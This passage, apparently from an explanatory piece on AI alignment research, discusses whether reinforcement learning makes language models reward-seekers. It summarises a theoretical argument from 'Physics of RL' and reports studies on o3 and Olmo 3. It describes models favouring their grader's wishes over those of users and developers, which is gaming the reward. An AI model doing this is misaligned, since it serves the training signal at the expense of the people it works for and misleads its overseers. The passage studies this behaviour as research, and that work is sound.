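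A simpler model in *Physics of RL* suggests why. A strategy that works in every environment can improve wherever the program practises, while a trick that works in only one improves only with practice there. With enough different environments, the general strategy can win even if it starts out very rare. This assumes that reward-seeking helps on average from the start and that its benefits transfer between environments at least as well as those of ordinary skills. The model also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, so varied training may simply favour general skills.

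The evidence from real language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.
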